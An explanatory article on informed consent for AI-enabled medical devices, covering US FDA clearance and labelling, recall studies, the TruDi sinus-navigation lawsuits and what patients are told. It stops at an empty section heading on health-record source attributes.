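# Informed consent for AI-enabled medical devices and software: why patients rarely know which equipment uses AI

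## Informed consent and AI-enabled medical devices

Informed consent is the ethical and legal requirement that a patient understand and freely agree to an intervention before a clinician carries it out. An AI-enabled medical device is a regulated medical product, either a machine or software, that uses a machine-learning model (a program whose behaviour comes from patterns in past data) for part of its function. Many scans and operations now involve such devices, but patients usually hear nothing about the equipment when they agree to the procedure.

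For example, a woman having a chest CT scan with contrast dye might sign a consent form that names the scan, the small dose of radiation and the chance of an allergic reaction to the dye. Software containing a trained model then removes noise from the scanner's raw measurements and produces the image the radiologist will read. A second program, also built on a trained model, checks the image for urgent problems, such as a clot in the lung. If it finds one, the scan moves up the radiologist's queue, but a scan with a problem it misses keeps its usual place. Nobody tells the woman about either program, and the doctor who ordered the scan may not know about them.

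The woman is hypothetical, but the example uses ordinary products. In *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) says it treats software that enhances a medical image as a medical device. The radiology news site AuntMinnie counted nine triage-and-notification products in a single update of the agency's public list, in *Radiology drives July FDA AI-enabled medical device update*.

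### What consent consists of

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent*, one person consents to another's doing something to her "under a certain description". The woman's description is roughly "a CT scan of the chest with contrast". She gives procedure-level consent, which covers the intervention, its risks and its alternatives without reference to the particular equipment. Technology-level disclosure would also tell her which device or software the hospital will use and that it contains AI. A description can always include more detail, such as the make of the scanner or the age of its X-ray tube, but the encyclopedia notes that there are logical limits to how specific consent can be. The dispute over AI is therefore about which details the description should include.

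Bioethicists usually break informed consent into elements. The Encyclopedia.com entry *Informed Consent* gives a list of seven that it takes from Tom Beauchamp and James Childress, and the five that matter most here are these:

- Capacity: the patient can understand and decide. In many Western jurisdictions the law presumes this of adults, as Hawkins and Charland (2020), in *Decision-Making Capacity*, point out.
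- Voluntariness: nobody is coercing her.
- Disclosure: the clinician gives her the relevant information.
- Understanding: she takes it in, which disclosure alone does not guarantee.
- Decision: she agrees or refuses, by signature, by word or by gesture.

(The full list adds the clinician's recommendation of a plan, and separates deciding on a plan from authorising it.)

The woman at the radiology desk has capacity, and nobody is forcing her. She probably understands what the form tells her, and she has decided. If anything is missing, it is disclosure, and the standard lists of what to disclose are not much help. The American Medical Association (AMA) asks physicians to cover the diagnosis, the nature and purpose of the recommended intervention, and the burdens, risks and expected benefits of every option, including no treatment. Its *Informed Consent* (2024) has no item for equipment or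 software. AI could fall under "nature" or "risks", but a physician who had never thought about AI could follow the list without mentioning it. The law requires doctors to disclose material information, meaning information that would matter to the patient's decision. Courts disagree about whose view of what matters should count.

For most of medical history, doctors did not require informed consent. The Hippocratic Oath, as excerpted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, advised physicians to conceal most things from the patient. *Informed Consent and Medical Artificial Intelligence* (Cohen, 2020) recounts that US courts did not begin to hold physicians liable for failing to inform patients until the early 1960s. The encyclopedia lists seven justifications that philosophers have since offered for requiring informed consent: protection of the patient's welfare, autonomy, prevention of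 abuse, trust, self-ownership, non-domination (nobody should be under another's arbitrary control) and personal integrity.

Some of these justifications support telling patients about equipment better than others. Protection gives a fairly weak reason to tell the woman about noise-reduction software, because she has no means of judging it. The encyclopedia makes a similar point about research on anonymised health records, where the main risk is technical and few patients could assess it. Self-ownership explains why nobody may touch her without permission, but property rights seldom oblige anyone to explain things. Trust gives a better reason, because a patient who finds out later that software ranked her scan may feel that the hospital kept something from her, even if the software worked perfectly. *How Could Artificial Intelligence Change the Doctor–Patient Relationship?* raises the worry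 that leaving AI unmentioned could damage both the basis of consent and public confidence in healthcare.

### Which acts need explicit consent

How formal consent needs to be depends on what the doctor is doing. The General Medical Council (GMC), which regulates doctors in the UK, expects them to have consent or other valid authority before they provide any treatment or care. Under the GMC's *Decision making and consent*, spoken consent is enough for most healthcare decisions, and a doctor may rely on non-verbal consent for quick examinations that are minimally invasive or non-invasive. Even then, the doctor should explain what is about to happen and why, and make clear that the patient can say no.

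Consent for surgery is relatively formal. The Royal College of Surgeons of England's *Consent Supported Decision Making* says it should be in writing, with the form signed at the end of a discussion of all reasonable options and their material risks. The signature is mostly good practice and evidence that the discussion took place. *Consent*, a guide from Medical Protection, an organisation that defends doctors in legal claims, notes that the law requires written consent in very few situations.

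Most tests require little formal consent. A patient who holds out an arm for a blood sample has given implied consent, which philosophers also call tacit consent, and US law does not require a form. Hospitals also ask patients to sign general consent paperwork on arrival. Bioethics Today's *Disclosure as Absolution in Medicine* calls this "front-door consent", a bundle of billing permissions, security expectations and state-mandated notices. Patients rarely read it, and their only choice is to accept it or go elsewhere. Cohen explains that some US states require informed consent only for surgery and other invasive procedures. In those states, a surgeon's use of AI might trigger a duty to inform, but a physician who used AI to decide whom to offer HIV-prevention drugs would have no such duty.

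According to the encyclopedia, robust consent becomes more necessary as an intervention becomes riskier, more consequential for the patient's life, more controversial or more intimate, and as the practitioner has more conflicts of interest and less supervision. Equipment is not one of these factors, so it matters only if it changes one of them, for instance by making a procedure riskier. Much imaging software is used in a part of medicine where patients have few consent conversations of any kind, so there would often be no conversation in which to mention AI.

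### Kinds of device

The FDA's draft guidance *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025) defines an AI-enabled device as a device with at least one software function that uses a model to achieve its purpose. A model is "a mathematical construct that generates an inference or prediction based on new input data". The label applies to the whole device even if the model does only one small job inside it.

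Medical AI can be embedded in equipment or run as standalone software. Embedded AI is a machine-learning component inside a larger piece of equipment, such as the noise-reduction model in the CT scanner, and is often not visible to the person using it. Standalone software, such as the program that reorders the radiologist's queue, is itself the medical device and runs on ordinary computers. The FDA calls these software *in* a medical device and software *as* a medical device, respectively. A radiologist will generally notice that her queue has been reordered, but she may have no reason to think about how the scanner turned measurements into a picture.

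Devices also differ in what the model does for the patient. The usual division, from *Are clinicians ethically obligated to disclose their use of medical machine learning* (2025), is between decision-support and treatment-delivery systems. A decision-support system gives a clinician information or a recommendation to weigh, such as an intensive-care patient's predicted chance of dying within 30 days. In a treatment-delivery system, the AI takes part in the treatment itself. For example, a navigation system may use a model to show a surgeon where the tip of an instrument is inside the patient's head.

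Cohen opens with a case of decision support. A man with prostate cancer is choosing between surgery and active surveillance. His physician recommends surgery and explains the steps, benefits and risks, including incontinence and erectile dysfunction. She does not tell him that she reached the recommendation through a machine-learning system that analysed his age, tumour size and other details from his health record. The software in the woman's CT scan ran after she had consented, but this system helped to produce the advice on which the man's consent rests. The case for telling him about it therefore seems stronger, though Cohen reads US case law to mean that doctors will generally not be liable for staying silent.

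The software in Cohen's case might not be a medical device. Under US law, decision-support software falls outside the definition of a device if it meets four conditions, which the FDA sets out in its 2026 guidance. It must not acquire, process or analyse a medical image or a signal from a diagnostic instrument. It must work with medical information, either about a patient or from other sources such as clinical studies. It must support or provide recommendations to a health professional. And it must let that professional independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that she does not rely primarily on the software. Both programs in the CT scan are devices because they fail the image condition. A system that reads a health record and shows its reasons could meet all four. Whether software is legally a device is therefore not a very good guide to whether a patient would want to hear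 about it.

The division into decision support and treatment delivery also leaves out some devices. In 2018 the FDA permitted the marketing of IDx-DR, which screens for diabetic eye disease in a primary-care office. It returns either a referral to an eye specialist or a recommendation to rescreen in 12 months, and no clinician needs to interpret the image. No one weighs its output as they would with decision support, and the device doesn't deliver treatment.

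### Three questions under one name

"Consent for medical AI" can mean different things. In *Artificial Intelligence and Large Language Models in Surgical Shared Decision-Making*, Koliou, Kourtidis and colleagues (2026) distinguish three issues: valid consent to the clinical intervention; whether AI's role in producing information, predictions or recommendations is material to that decision; and the lawful processing of the patient's data.

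The woman's consent to the CT scan is probably valid, but it is arguable whether the triage program is material to her decision. Data-protection law determines whether the hospital may send her images to the software company's servers, regardless of what she was told about the model. The discussion here covers the validity of consent and the materiality of AI, and addresses data only where it affects one of them.

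Institutions often combine information about the use of patients' data with information about their care. According to *Radiology artificial intelligence for prioritized imaging and diagnosis of lung cancer*, an interview study from Northern Ireland, information that the National Health Service (NHS) publishes for patients describes how AI may be used in their care, treats consent to it as implied, and also explains how the NHS's collaborators may train models on patient data. *The ACPGBI AI taskforce report*, from a taskforce of British and Irish bowel surgeons, recommends documenting consent separately for treatment, for data use and for the development of AI tools. Data use has also received more attention than the use of AI in care. When the AMA revised its opinion on informed consent in 2024, it added a sentence about who can see patients' health data and how others may use it, but nothing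 about the software used in their care.

Koliou and colleagues describe two opposite mistakes in judging what is material to consent. One is to treat every hidden software contribution as a separate consent issue, which makes the important information harder to find. The other is to treat predictive or generative systems as ordinary software even when their output is uncertain or changes the treatment. They would base disclosure on the system's actual role, so a patient-specific risk estimate would need individual mention but grammar-checking a leaflet would not.

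### Telling and asking

If AI's role is material, the hospital still has to choose between notification, which tells the patient that it uses AI, and consent, which also asks for a decision. A poster in the radiology waiting room is notification. Asking "May we use this software on your scan?" is a request for consent, and it obliges the hospital to offer an alternative to a patient who says no. That is fairly easy for the queue program, since a radiologist can read scans in order of arrival, but harder for a model built into the only CT scanner in the building.

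Participants in a focus-group study, *Exploring the Ethical and Practical Considerations of Artificial Intelligence*, seemed to have different ideas of what informed consent involves. A bioinformatician asked whether surgeons should seek permission to use a particular type of suture, and what they should do if the patient demanded a different one against their judgement. A patient advocate in the same group called for "informed consent" but went on to describe a clear, plain-language account of how clinicians reach their decisions, which is closer to notification. Some of the apparent disagreement in this field probably arises because one person asks for an explanation and another thinks they are asking for a veto.

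Papers disagree about how much of a veto patients should have. *How Could Artificial Intelligence Change the Doctor–Patient Relationship?* asserts that there is no precedent for obtaining permission before using a technology in diagnosis or treatment. Taken literally, this is too strong, since a patient who agrees to a pacemaker has agreed to a technology, but it fairly describes how hospitals choose between scanners. *Patient Refusal of LLM-Assisted Care*, on clinicians' use of large language models, argues that patients have strong claims over what happens to their bodies and health information, but much less certain claims over the tools a clinician thinks with. *Artificial Intelligence in Gynecology and Obstetrics* says clinicians should respect a refusal wherever a clinically reasonable alternative exists.

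Mello, Char and Xu (2025), in *Ethical Obligations to Inform Patients About Use of AI Tools*, turn the distinction into a rule that scores a tool on the physical harm it could cause and on how far patients could act on being told about it. Stanford Law School's *Consent All the Way Down*, which goes on to criticise the rule, summarises it as calling for consent for tools that score high on both measures, notification for those that score high on one, and neither for those that score low on both. A missed clot is a serious harm, so the queue program might well call for at least notification.

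### From manufacturer to patient

A clinician cannot tell a patient about software, or ask about it, if she does not know it is there. The information the woman could get about her scan starts with the manufacturer, which knows what data it trained the model on and how it tested the model. The manufacturer also writes the labelling (the instructions, warnings and descriptions that come with the device), mostly for professionals, and applies to a regulator for permission to sell the device.

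The FDA keeps a public list of authorised devices that use AI, partly so that patients and providers can identify them. The agency says in *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* that the list is not comprehensive. It finds entries mainly by looking for AI-related terms in published summaries and device classifications, and the summaries leave out most of what an application may contain. A device can easily be missing if its summary never mentions AI. The woman would also need the product's name to look it up, which only the hospital could tell her.

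The hospital buys the scanner and the triage program, installs their updates and writes the consent form, often through departments that have little to do with one another. A doctor orders the scan, a radiographer runs it, and a radiologist, whom the patient may never meet, reads it. The patient is the last to get any information, and learns only what the hospital has put on the form and what the person at the desk knows.

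## How AI gets into medical equipment

Manufacturers put machine-learning models in different parts of a product. A model may help form the image inside a scanner, check a finished image, draw markings on a surgeon's screen, or run on a company server that receives signals from an implant. Whether a clinician will notice the model depends largely on where it is.

### Four devices

An MRI scanner records radio signals from the body, and a computer converts them into a picture, a step called reconstruction. GE HealthCare's Air Recon DL uses a deep neural network (a model with many layers of simple calculations) for part of this step. The resulting image has less noise than conventional reconstruction would leave, so hospitals can get clearer pictures or shorten the scan. The company counted Air Recon DL among 42 of its products on the FDA's list of AI-enabled devices, according to AuntMinnie's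 *GE Healthcare tops FDA AI device list*.

The radiologist sees what looks like an ordinary MRI image. The radiographer at the console is more likely to notice the AI, because this kind of software generally lets her choose how strongly to reduce the noise, or leave the feature off. But hospitals tend to fix the setting in advance for each type of scan, so she may seldom think about it. The doctor who ordered the scan never sees the console.

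AI triage software analyzes scans after they are taken. In November 2026 the FDA cleared a2z-Omni-Triage, which checks CT scans of the abdomen and pelvis for nine findings, including a perforated bowel, a collapsed lung and a fractured tailbone (Hall, 2026, *FDA Clears Emerging AI Triage Software for Nine Findings on Abdominopelvic CT*). If the software detects a possible finding, it alerts the radiologist, who still reads the scan as usual and can disregard the alert. The software is separate from the scanner, so a hospital can turn it off and keep scanning.

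This AI is fairly visible when it raises an alert, but a scan it wrongly passes over looks the same to the radiologist as one with nothing urgent on it. She may also lose track of what the software checks for. The same company already had clearance for a product covering seven findings when it won clearance for another covering ten, according to Imaging Technology News' *a2z Radiology AI Expands Abdomen-Pelvis CT Triage Portfolio* (2026). The clearance for ten came in September, two months before the product with nine.

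In surgical navigation, the AI's output appears during the operation. Smith+Nephew's TESSA is a navigation system for arthroscopy, which is keyhole surgery inside a joint. *FDA clears Smith+Nephew's AI-powered arthroscopy platform* (Eydis, 2026) describes how it works. The patient has an MRI or CT scan before surgery, and AI on a remote server turns the scan into a three-dimensional model of the patient's anatomy. During the operation, the system lays this model over the live video from the camera in the joint. The surgeon can hardly miss the overlay, and she could presumably ignore it and work from the plain video, as surgeons did before. But she cannot have the overlay without the AI, because the AI generated it. She also cannot easily check, with instruments already in the joint, whether the AI drew a boundary in the right place.

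The fourth device, Medtronic's LINQ monitor, stays under the skin of the patient's chest for years and records the heart's rhythm. When it detects what may be an abnormal rhythm or a pause, it stores the episode and sends it to the company's network. There, deep-learning algorithms called AccuRhythm AI classify the episode as real or false and remove false alerts before the clinic receives the rest.

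Medtronic says the algorithms in its AI-assisted monitors have greatly reduced false alerts while keeping the true ones, but can misclassify real abnormal rhythms or pauses, according to a February 2026 Reuters investigation reprinted in Tuoi Tre News' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (2026). Reuters found at least 16 reports to the FDA that the monitors had failed to recognise abnormal rhythms or pauses. None of the reports mentioned an injury. Medtronic told Reuters it had reviewed all 16 and found only one missed event. It blamed some of the others on how data was displayed or on "user confusion", and declined to explain each one fully.

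A cardiologist using Medtronic's LINQ monitor sees a shorter list of alerts but can't tell from it which ones the software removed. Reuters does not report whether a clinic can turn the filter off for one patient. Because the algorithms run on the network and not in the implant, Medtronic can change them years after a patient received the monitor and signed the consent form.

Clinicians handle some AI output directly. Innolitics' *Q2 2026 AI/ML FDA Clearances and De Novos*, a consultancy's table of recent authorisations, lists a program that outlines brain tumours on MRI scans for radiotherapy. Clinicians review and correct the outlines before treatment, so they know that software drew the first version and could tell the patient.

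### Clearance against an older device

Most AI-enabled devices reach the US market through 510(k) clearance, in which the manufacturer shows that its product is substantially equivalent to a predicate, a device already legally on sale. The new device must have the same intended use as the predicate. It may use different technology if that technology does not raise different questions of safety or effectiveness and the manufacturer's data show that the device is about as safe and effective as the predicate.

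The predicate does not have to contain AI. An MRI scanner with a neural network in its reconstruction software has the same purpose as one without, which is to produce images for a doctor to interpret, so the older scanner can serve as the predicate. Alexander Everhart, who studies device regulation at Washington University in St. Louis, told Reuters that makers of AI-enabled devices satisfy the FDA by citing earlier devices with no AI. He accepts that presenting a new device as an update of an old one is long-established practice, but thinks AI makes it riskier.

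Clearance also seldom depends on trials in patients. Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025), in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, point out that the 510(k) route does not require prospective human studies, which enrol patients and follow them over time. Many manufacturers test on stored scans or recordings instead. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, searched trial registers and journals for every device on the FDA's list up to December 2025. Lunde linked 34 of them to a registered prospective trial. Only three had studies of outcomes such as death, illness or hospital readmission.

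The FDA does scrutinize these products. Carey, in *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments*, cites an April 2026 decision letter in which the agency reviewed several years of applications for one type of computer-aided detection or diagnosis software and found that it had put every one on hold. The reasons in each case included problems with the performance tests or their results, even though many of the manufacturers already had a similar product on the market. It is less certain that the agency can keep up this scrutiny. Current and former FDA scientists told Reuters that about 15 of the 40 staff in its main unit for assessing imaging AI left or lost their jobs in early 2025. The health department, which includes the FDA, says the agency applies the same rigorous standards to devices with AI as to any other product.

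A device with no suitable predicate, such as TESSA, goes through De Novo classification instead. The FDA then defines a new type of device, and later products can cite the first one as their predicate. Most AI, though, goes through the 510(k) route, so hospitals receive a product with a new AI model as the next version of something they already know.

### Updates and change plans

A manufacturer can add AI to equipment a hospital already owns by updating its software, either through an engineer or over a network. If the change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, the manufacturer must first obtain a new 510(k) clearance. For smaller changes, it can usually document its reasoning internally and go ahead. The hospital's purchase record may therefore describe a scanner without AI, even though the scanner has had it for years.

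Manufacturers can also get permission for changes in advance. In a predetermined change control plan, the company describes the modifications it expects to make, how it will test each one, and what risks each could bring. The FDA reviews the plan with the device, and the company can then make the listed changes without applying again, as long as it follows the plan. For example, it might retrain a triage model on scans from more hospitals and release the new version only if it detects at least as many clots as the old one.

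These plans suit machine learning, because a model often improves with more data and a full application for every retraining would be slow. They have become a routine part of regulation. The FDA's *CDRH New* (2026), a log of announcements from its device centre, records that in June 2026 the agency classified a type of imaging software whose official name ends "With Predetermined Change Control Plan". Under such a plan, two patients who have the same scan on the same machine six months apart may have different models applied to their images under the same product name.

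The software company Harrison.ai petitioned the FDA to exempt four types of radiology software, including triage programs, from 510(k) review under certain conditions. Carey reports that most of the more than 45 public comments opposed the idea. The FDA refused in April 2026 and pointed manufacturers to change control plans instead. In September, it published another notice on exempting such software, so the refusal may not be final.

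In refusing the petition, the FDA rejected its argument that radiologists would readily detect any software change that affected safety because they look at the same images themselves. When a program marks a spot on a screening mammogram as suspicious, the doctor often cannot tell whether the program is right without a biopsy. So even a radiologist who sees the AI's output every day might not realise that an update had made it worse.

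### The TruDi navigation system

The TruDi Navigation System, used in sinus surgery, is probably the best-documented case of a manufacturer adding AI to a device already on sale. A surgeon who works through the nostril is close to the eyes, the brain and the carotid arteries, so she needs to know exactly where her instrument is. TruDi had been on the market for about three years when Acclarent, then a unit of Johnson & Johnson, announced in 2021 that the system's software would use machine learning, which the company called "a leap forward".

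According to the Reuters investigation, the new software identifies parts of the patient's anatomy and calculates the shortest valid path between two points the surgeon chooses. Acclarent calls the path feature TruPath. The surgeon can see the path on screen, but Reuters does not say whether she can turn off the machine learning and still use the rest of the navigation.

Before the change, the FDA had received unconfirmed reports of seven malfunctions and one injury. Afterwards it received at least 100 reports of malfunctions and adverse events. According to these reports, at least 10 people were injured between late 2021 and November 2025, and in most cases the system had allegedly given the surgeon the wrong position for the instruments. Cerebrospinal fluid reportedly leaked from one patient's nose. In another case, the surgeon reportedly punctured the base of the patient's skull. Two patients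 reportedly had strokes after damage to a major artery, and both sued in Texas.

In June 2022, Erin Ralph's surgeon in Fort Worth, Marc Dean, was inflating a small balloon to widen the opening of a sinus, a minimally invasive treatment for chronic sinusitis. Ralph alleges that TruDi "misled and misdirected" him and that the operation injured a carotid artery, which led to a clot and a stroke. In court, her lawyer argued from Dean's own records that the surgeon did not realise how close he was to the artery. Ralph spent five days in intensive care, and surgeons removed part of her skull to give her brain room to swell. More than a year later, she said she still had trouble walking without a brace.

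Donna Fernihough had the same kind of operation with the same surgeon in May 2023. She alleges that her carotid artery "blew", that blood sprayed as far as an Acclarent representative who was watching, and that she had a stroke that day. Her suit also claims that Acclarent's president wanted AI in the product as a marketing tool, that Dean warned the company of unresolved problems, and that the company settled for a goal of 80% accuracy for some of the new technology. Reuters could not establish whether Dean gave the warning, and a court order keeps the supporting documents private.

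Dean had a financial tie to Acclarent, a kind of interest that consent law addresses separately. Federal records show that he received more than $550,000 in consulting fees from the company between 2014 and 2024, including at least $135,000 related to TruDi. His attorney said he could not comment because of patient privacy and the litigation. Integra LifeSciences, which bought Acclarent and TruDi in 2024, said Dean is no longer a consultant on the product.

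Acclarent denies the allegations in both suits and says it distributed TruDi but did not design or make it. Integra says there is no credible evidence of a causal connection between any injury and the navigation system or its AI. It says the reports show only that surgeons were using a TruDi system when something went wrong.

Integra has a point about the reports. They rose steeply, from eight in about three years to at least 100 in about four, but the figures do not include the number of operations. If surgeons used TruDi far more often after 2021, reports would have risen even if the software had not changed. The FDA cautions that such reports often lack detail, that several sometimes describe the same incident, and that they cannot by themselves establish blame. Publicity and lawsuits can also prompt people to report.

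The reported errors are also hard to attribute to the AI because most concern the position of the instrument. Acclarent says the AI identifies anatomy and plans paths, and navigation systems tracked instruments long before they had any machine learning. The AI could still be at fault if adding it disturbed the rest of the system. Fernihough's suit similarly claims that the AI made the integrated product inconsistent and inaccurate, or worsened an existing tendency. To test that claim, an engineer would need the logs from the operations and both versions of the software.

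No court appears to have ruled on whether the AI caused either injury. In June 2024, the Fort Worth appeals court told the trial court in Ralph's case to vacate an order it had granted her, but that ruling, *In Re Acclarent, Inc. v. the State of Texas* (Walker, 2024), did not address the cause of her stroke. Both suits were still pending when Reuters published its report in February 2026.

Reuters does not say what either woman knew about the equipment before her operation. A consent form for this procedure would normally name the balloon treatment and its risks, and it would have read the same before and after 2021.

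### The FDA's list

TruDi is one of a large and growing number of AI-enabled devices. The FDA updated its public list of these devices on 4 September 2026. The list gives no total, but IntuitionLabs' *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List* (2026), a guide from a commercial firm, counts 1,614 entries in that update. The yearly numbers in The Medical Futurist's *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices* add up to a similar total of 1,616.

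The first two entries on the FDA's list of AI-enabled devices are cervical cancer screening systems authorised in 1995. About 60% of the entries date from 2023 or later. The Medical Futurist counts 335 devices for 2025, the most of any year, while the trade news site MedTech Dive counts 331. Radiology accounts for 1,230 entries, roughly three quarters of the total, and cardiology is second with 154. A patient is therefore most likely to encounter an AI-enabled device during a scan.

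The number of entries on the FDA's list of AI-enabled devices is a rough guide to how much AI there is in hospitals. Each entry is a submission rather than a product line, so one company's successive triage programs can appear several times. A change made under a pre-authorised plan needs no new submission, so it adds no entry. The list also doesn't show how many hospitals use a device, so a program that one clinic bought counts the same as software in thousands of scanners.

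The FDA warns that its list of AI-enabled devices is incomplete. Its search for AI-related terms can miss a device, and a newly authorised device has to wait for a later update if the agency has not yet published its summary. *FDA's Latest Lists for Digital Health Technologies* (Lenz, 2025) notes that no updates appeared between September 2024 and July 2025. The agency plans to tag devices that contain large language models, and it now encourages manufacturers to put the relevant information in their public summaries. Until manufacturers do so consistently, a hospital cannot conclude that a scanner missing from the list has no AI.

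### Recalls

Lee and colleagues matched the 950 AI-enabled devices on the list in November 2024 to the FDA's recall database. They found 182 recalls, which involved 60 of the devices (6.3%). Of these recalls, 79 (43%) came within a year of clearance, about twice the share that earlier research had found for all 510(k) devices. Diagnostic or measurement errors accounted for 109 recalls.

The 43% is a share of recalls, not of devices. The researchers estimated that 96.6% of the devices went through their first year without a recall. They also counted every pairing of a recall number with a device as a separate event, so a single fault could count several times. A recall in the FDA's sense does not always take a product off the market, and can be a software fix or a change to the instructions.

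Lee and colleagues found that devices without any reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall, and devices from publicly traded companies had 5.9 times the odds. They suggest that investors may push public companies to launch early, though they say this needs more research. Large companies also tend to sell more units, so there are more chances for someone to notice a fault. The researchers acknowledge that they relied on public summaries for the validation data, left out software updates not labelled as recalls, and had little follow-up for devices cleared after 2022. Gaps in the FDA's list also affect the study. A health department spokesperson told Healthcare Brew (2025), a trade publication, that the department "is not able to confirm" the numbers.

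*Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports a lower count. Of 903 devices that the FDA had authorised by August 2024, 43 (4.8%) had a recall, with a median time from authorisation to recall of about 15 months. Recalls were again less common among devices with a clinical performance study (2.6%) than among those without (7.8%), but this link was much less certain after adjusting for other features of the devices.

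The study's clearest result is that 12.1% of products combining software with a physical device had a recall, compared with 2.1% of standalone programs. The difference held up after adjustment. Embedded AI is in the group with more recalls, and clinicians are less likely to notice it than other AI. The models may not be the cause, since a machine also has cables, batteries and moving parts that can fail. It is hard to tell from the recall data, because the standard code for software problems covers both ordinary programming and AI.

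## What manufacturers disclose, and to whom

Manufacturers use the documents below to disclose some of what they know about an AI model. No general US rule requires them to state in any of these documents that a device uses AI.

| Document | Who receives it | Must it mention AI? |
|---|---|---|
| Public authorisation summary | Anyone who looks it up on the FDA's website | No, though the FDA encourages it |
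| Instructions for use | The hospital and the staff who use the device | Recommended in US draft guidance; the EU's AI Act will in effect require it for most AI-enabled devices |
| Marketing material | Hospital buyers, doctors and sometimes the public | No, but it must not mislead |
| Patient leaflet | Mainly patients who use the device themselves | Recommended in US draft guidance |
| Implant card | Patients with an implant | No |

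Manufacturers are most likely to mention AI in their marketing material, because AI helps to sell equipment. Acclarent, for instance, promoted the machine learning in its TruDi navigation system in an announcement to the trade. A patient about to have sinus surgery would have had little reason to read it.

### Public summaries

When the FDA clears a device through the 510(k) route, it usually publishes a summary written by the manufacturer. The summary must describe the device, its intended use, how its technology compares with that of the predicate device, and the tests that support the claim of equivalence. It has no required item on AI. Instead of a summary, the manufacturer may file a short statement promising to send safety and effectiveness information to anyone who asks.

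In 2025, researchers writing in *npj Digital Medicine* scored 1,012 published summaries of AI-enabled devices that the FDA had authorised up to December 2024. Their 17-point scale covered how the manufacturer developed the model and how well it performed. The average score was 3.3. Scores rose by only 0.88 points (95% confidence interval 0.54 to 1.23) after 2021, when the FDA issued principles for good machine-learning practice. Nearly half of the summaries reported no clinical study, more than half gave no performance figure such as sensitivity (the share of true cases a test detects), and few described the training data.

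The scores measure what the public can read, and the FDA may have seen much more in the confidential application. The scores are also a little unfair to some products, such as software that removes noise from an image, which doesn't diagnose anything and so has no sensitivity to report. Even so, a hospital comparing two triage programs would want most of the missing items.

Loganathan, Friedman and colleagues, in *Current state of Food and Drug Administration-approved artificial intelligence/machine learning medical devices*, examined how the summaries for 1,016 devices describe their AI. The summaries gave no AI-specific detail for 158 devices (15.6%), used only basic AI terms for 28.6%, and named a technique such as deep learning for 55.8%. Even a named technique is not very informative, since two programs can both use deep learning and differ greatly in how many blood clots they miss.

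Lenz, who advises companies on device regulation, heard from clinicians at a 2025 conference that they often struggled to find out how well AI software performs.

### Labelling and model cards

Labelling goes to the people who operate the device. US law requires a prescription device's labelling to include directions that let a licensed practitioner use it safely for its intended purpose. The FDA has added binding requirements for some types of AI software. The labelling of a triage program like the one in the CT example must summarise its performance tests and describe situations in which it may fail. But this rule covers one class of product, not every scanner that contains an AI model.

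In its January 2025 draft guidance, the FDA proposed much fuller labelling for all AI-enabled devices. It advises manufacturers to state that the device uses AI and explain how the AI serves the device's purpose. The labelling should also cover:

- what goes into the model, what its output means and how far it automates the task;
- where the training and test data came from, how many cases there were and who the patients were;
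- performance, with confidence intervals, including in subgroups by characteristics such as age, sex and race;
- known limitations, even those too minor to need a formal warning;
- any settings that the hospital can change, and how staff can tell which setting is active.

As an example of a limitation, the agency describes a model whose training data included only a few patients with a rare form of a disease. A doctor would benefit from knowing this when the model suggests a diagnosis of that rare form.

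The draft also includes a sample model card, a short standard summary of a model's purpose, intended users and supporting evidence. Cards are optional, but the FDA suggests that manufacturers could put one in the labelling, and gives an example of a public 510(k) summary that contains one. A hospital that received cards in a common format could compare products without searching several manuals for the same figures.

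The draft has no legal force. In FDA guidance, the word "should" marks a recommendation, and even a final version would let companies meet the law in another way. The guidance was still a draft in 2026. That February, *What FDA Guidance Means for the Future of Health Software* (2026), the law firm Covington's review of two other FDA documents, said companies hoping for comprehensive new AI policy would have to keep waiting. A manufacturer might still follow the draft because it shows what FDA reviewers expect to see in an application.

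Hospitals would gain more from the FDA's draft guidance than patients would. It defines users broadly enough to include technicians, maintenance staff and administrators who decide how to deploy a device. So the department that buys a scanner, as well as the radiologist, ought to be able to understand the statement that it uses AI. Patients and caregivers count as users if they operate the device, interpret its result or make decisions based on it. If a device is intended for them, the manufacturer should provide material on its purpose, risks and limitations at a suitable reading level.

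"Make decisions based on the result" could cover many patients, including Cohen's man with prostate cancer, who was choosing between surgery and surveillance on advice that came partly from a model. But the draft's recommendation concerns devices *intended* for use by patients or caregivers, and a manufacturer would normally describe such a system as a tool for doctors. The woman having a CT scan doesn't operate the scanner or interpret the image, so she would get no leaflet about its software.

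FDA scientists wrote in a 2024 article that few AI software products on the market carried information about their algorithms that made sense to consumers, according to AuntMinnie's *FDA defines 'transparency' for AI medical devices*. They based the article on workshops with groups that included patients, providers and manufacturers.

### Identifiers and implant cards

Most medical devices in the US carry a unique device identifier, a code that hospitals can scan or type in. Standalone software displays the code on its start-up screen or in a menu. Anyone can look up the code in a public FDA database, which has fields for the brand name, the version or model, the type of product and whether the device is safe in an MRI scanner. The database has no field for AI, though manufacturers may choose to mention it in a free-text description.

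A hospital could still use the identifier to check whether a device uses AI. The database entry normally includes the device's FDA submission number, which leads to the public summary if there is one. This takes several steps for each product and fails when the summary doesn't mention AI. A yes-or-no field for AI in the database would let a hospital check its whole equipment list automatically.

Identifiers are also a poor guide to which AI model is running. The FDA notes that a new version of a device needs a new identifier, but the rules let the manufacturer set how much devices can differ and still count as the same version, so a retrained model may keep the old identifier. When the model is built into a scanner, the identifier on the casing refers to the scanner rather than the AI model.

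Under the EU's Medical Device Regulation, the manufacturer of an implant must supply a card with the device's name, model, serial or lot number and unique identifier, and the hospital must give it to the patient. The manufacturer must also explain any warnings, the implant's expected lifetime and any follow-up it needs, in language a lay person can understand. Some simple items, such as stitches, dental fillings and screws, are exempt. The US has no such general rule, though makers of pacemakers and similar implants usually supply a card.

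The EU doesn't require the implant card to mention AI, and a description printed on it could become outdated. The algorithms behind Medtronic's LINQ heart monitor, for example, run on the company's network and may change while the patient carries the same card. The web address on the card would be a better place to disclose AI, if the manufacturer kept a current description of the software there.

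### Source attributes in health records

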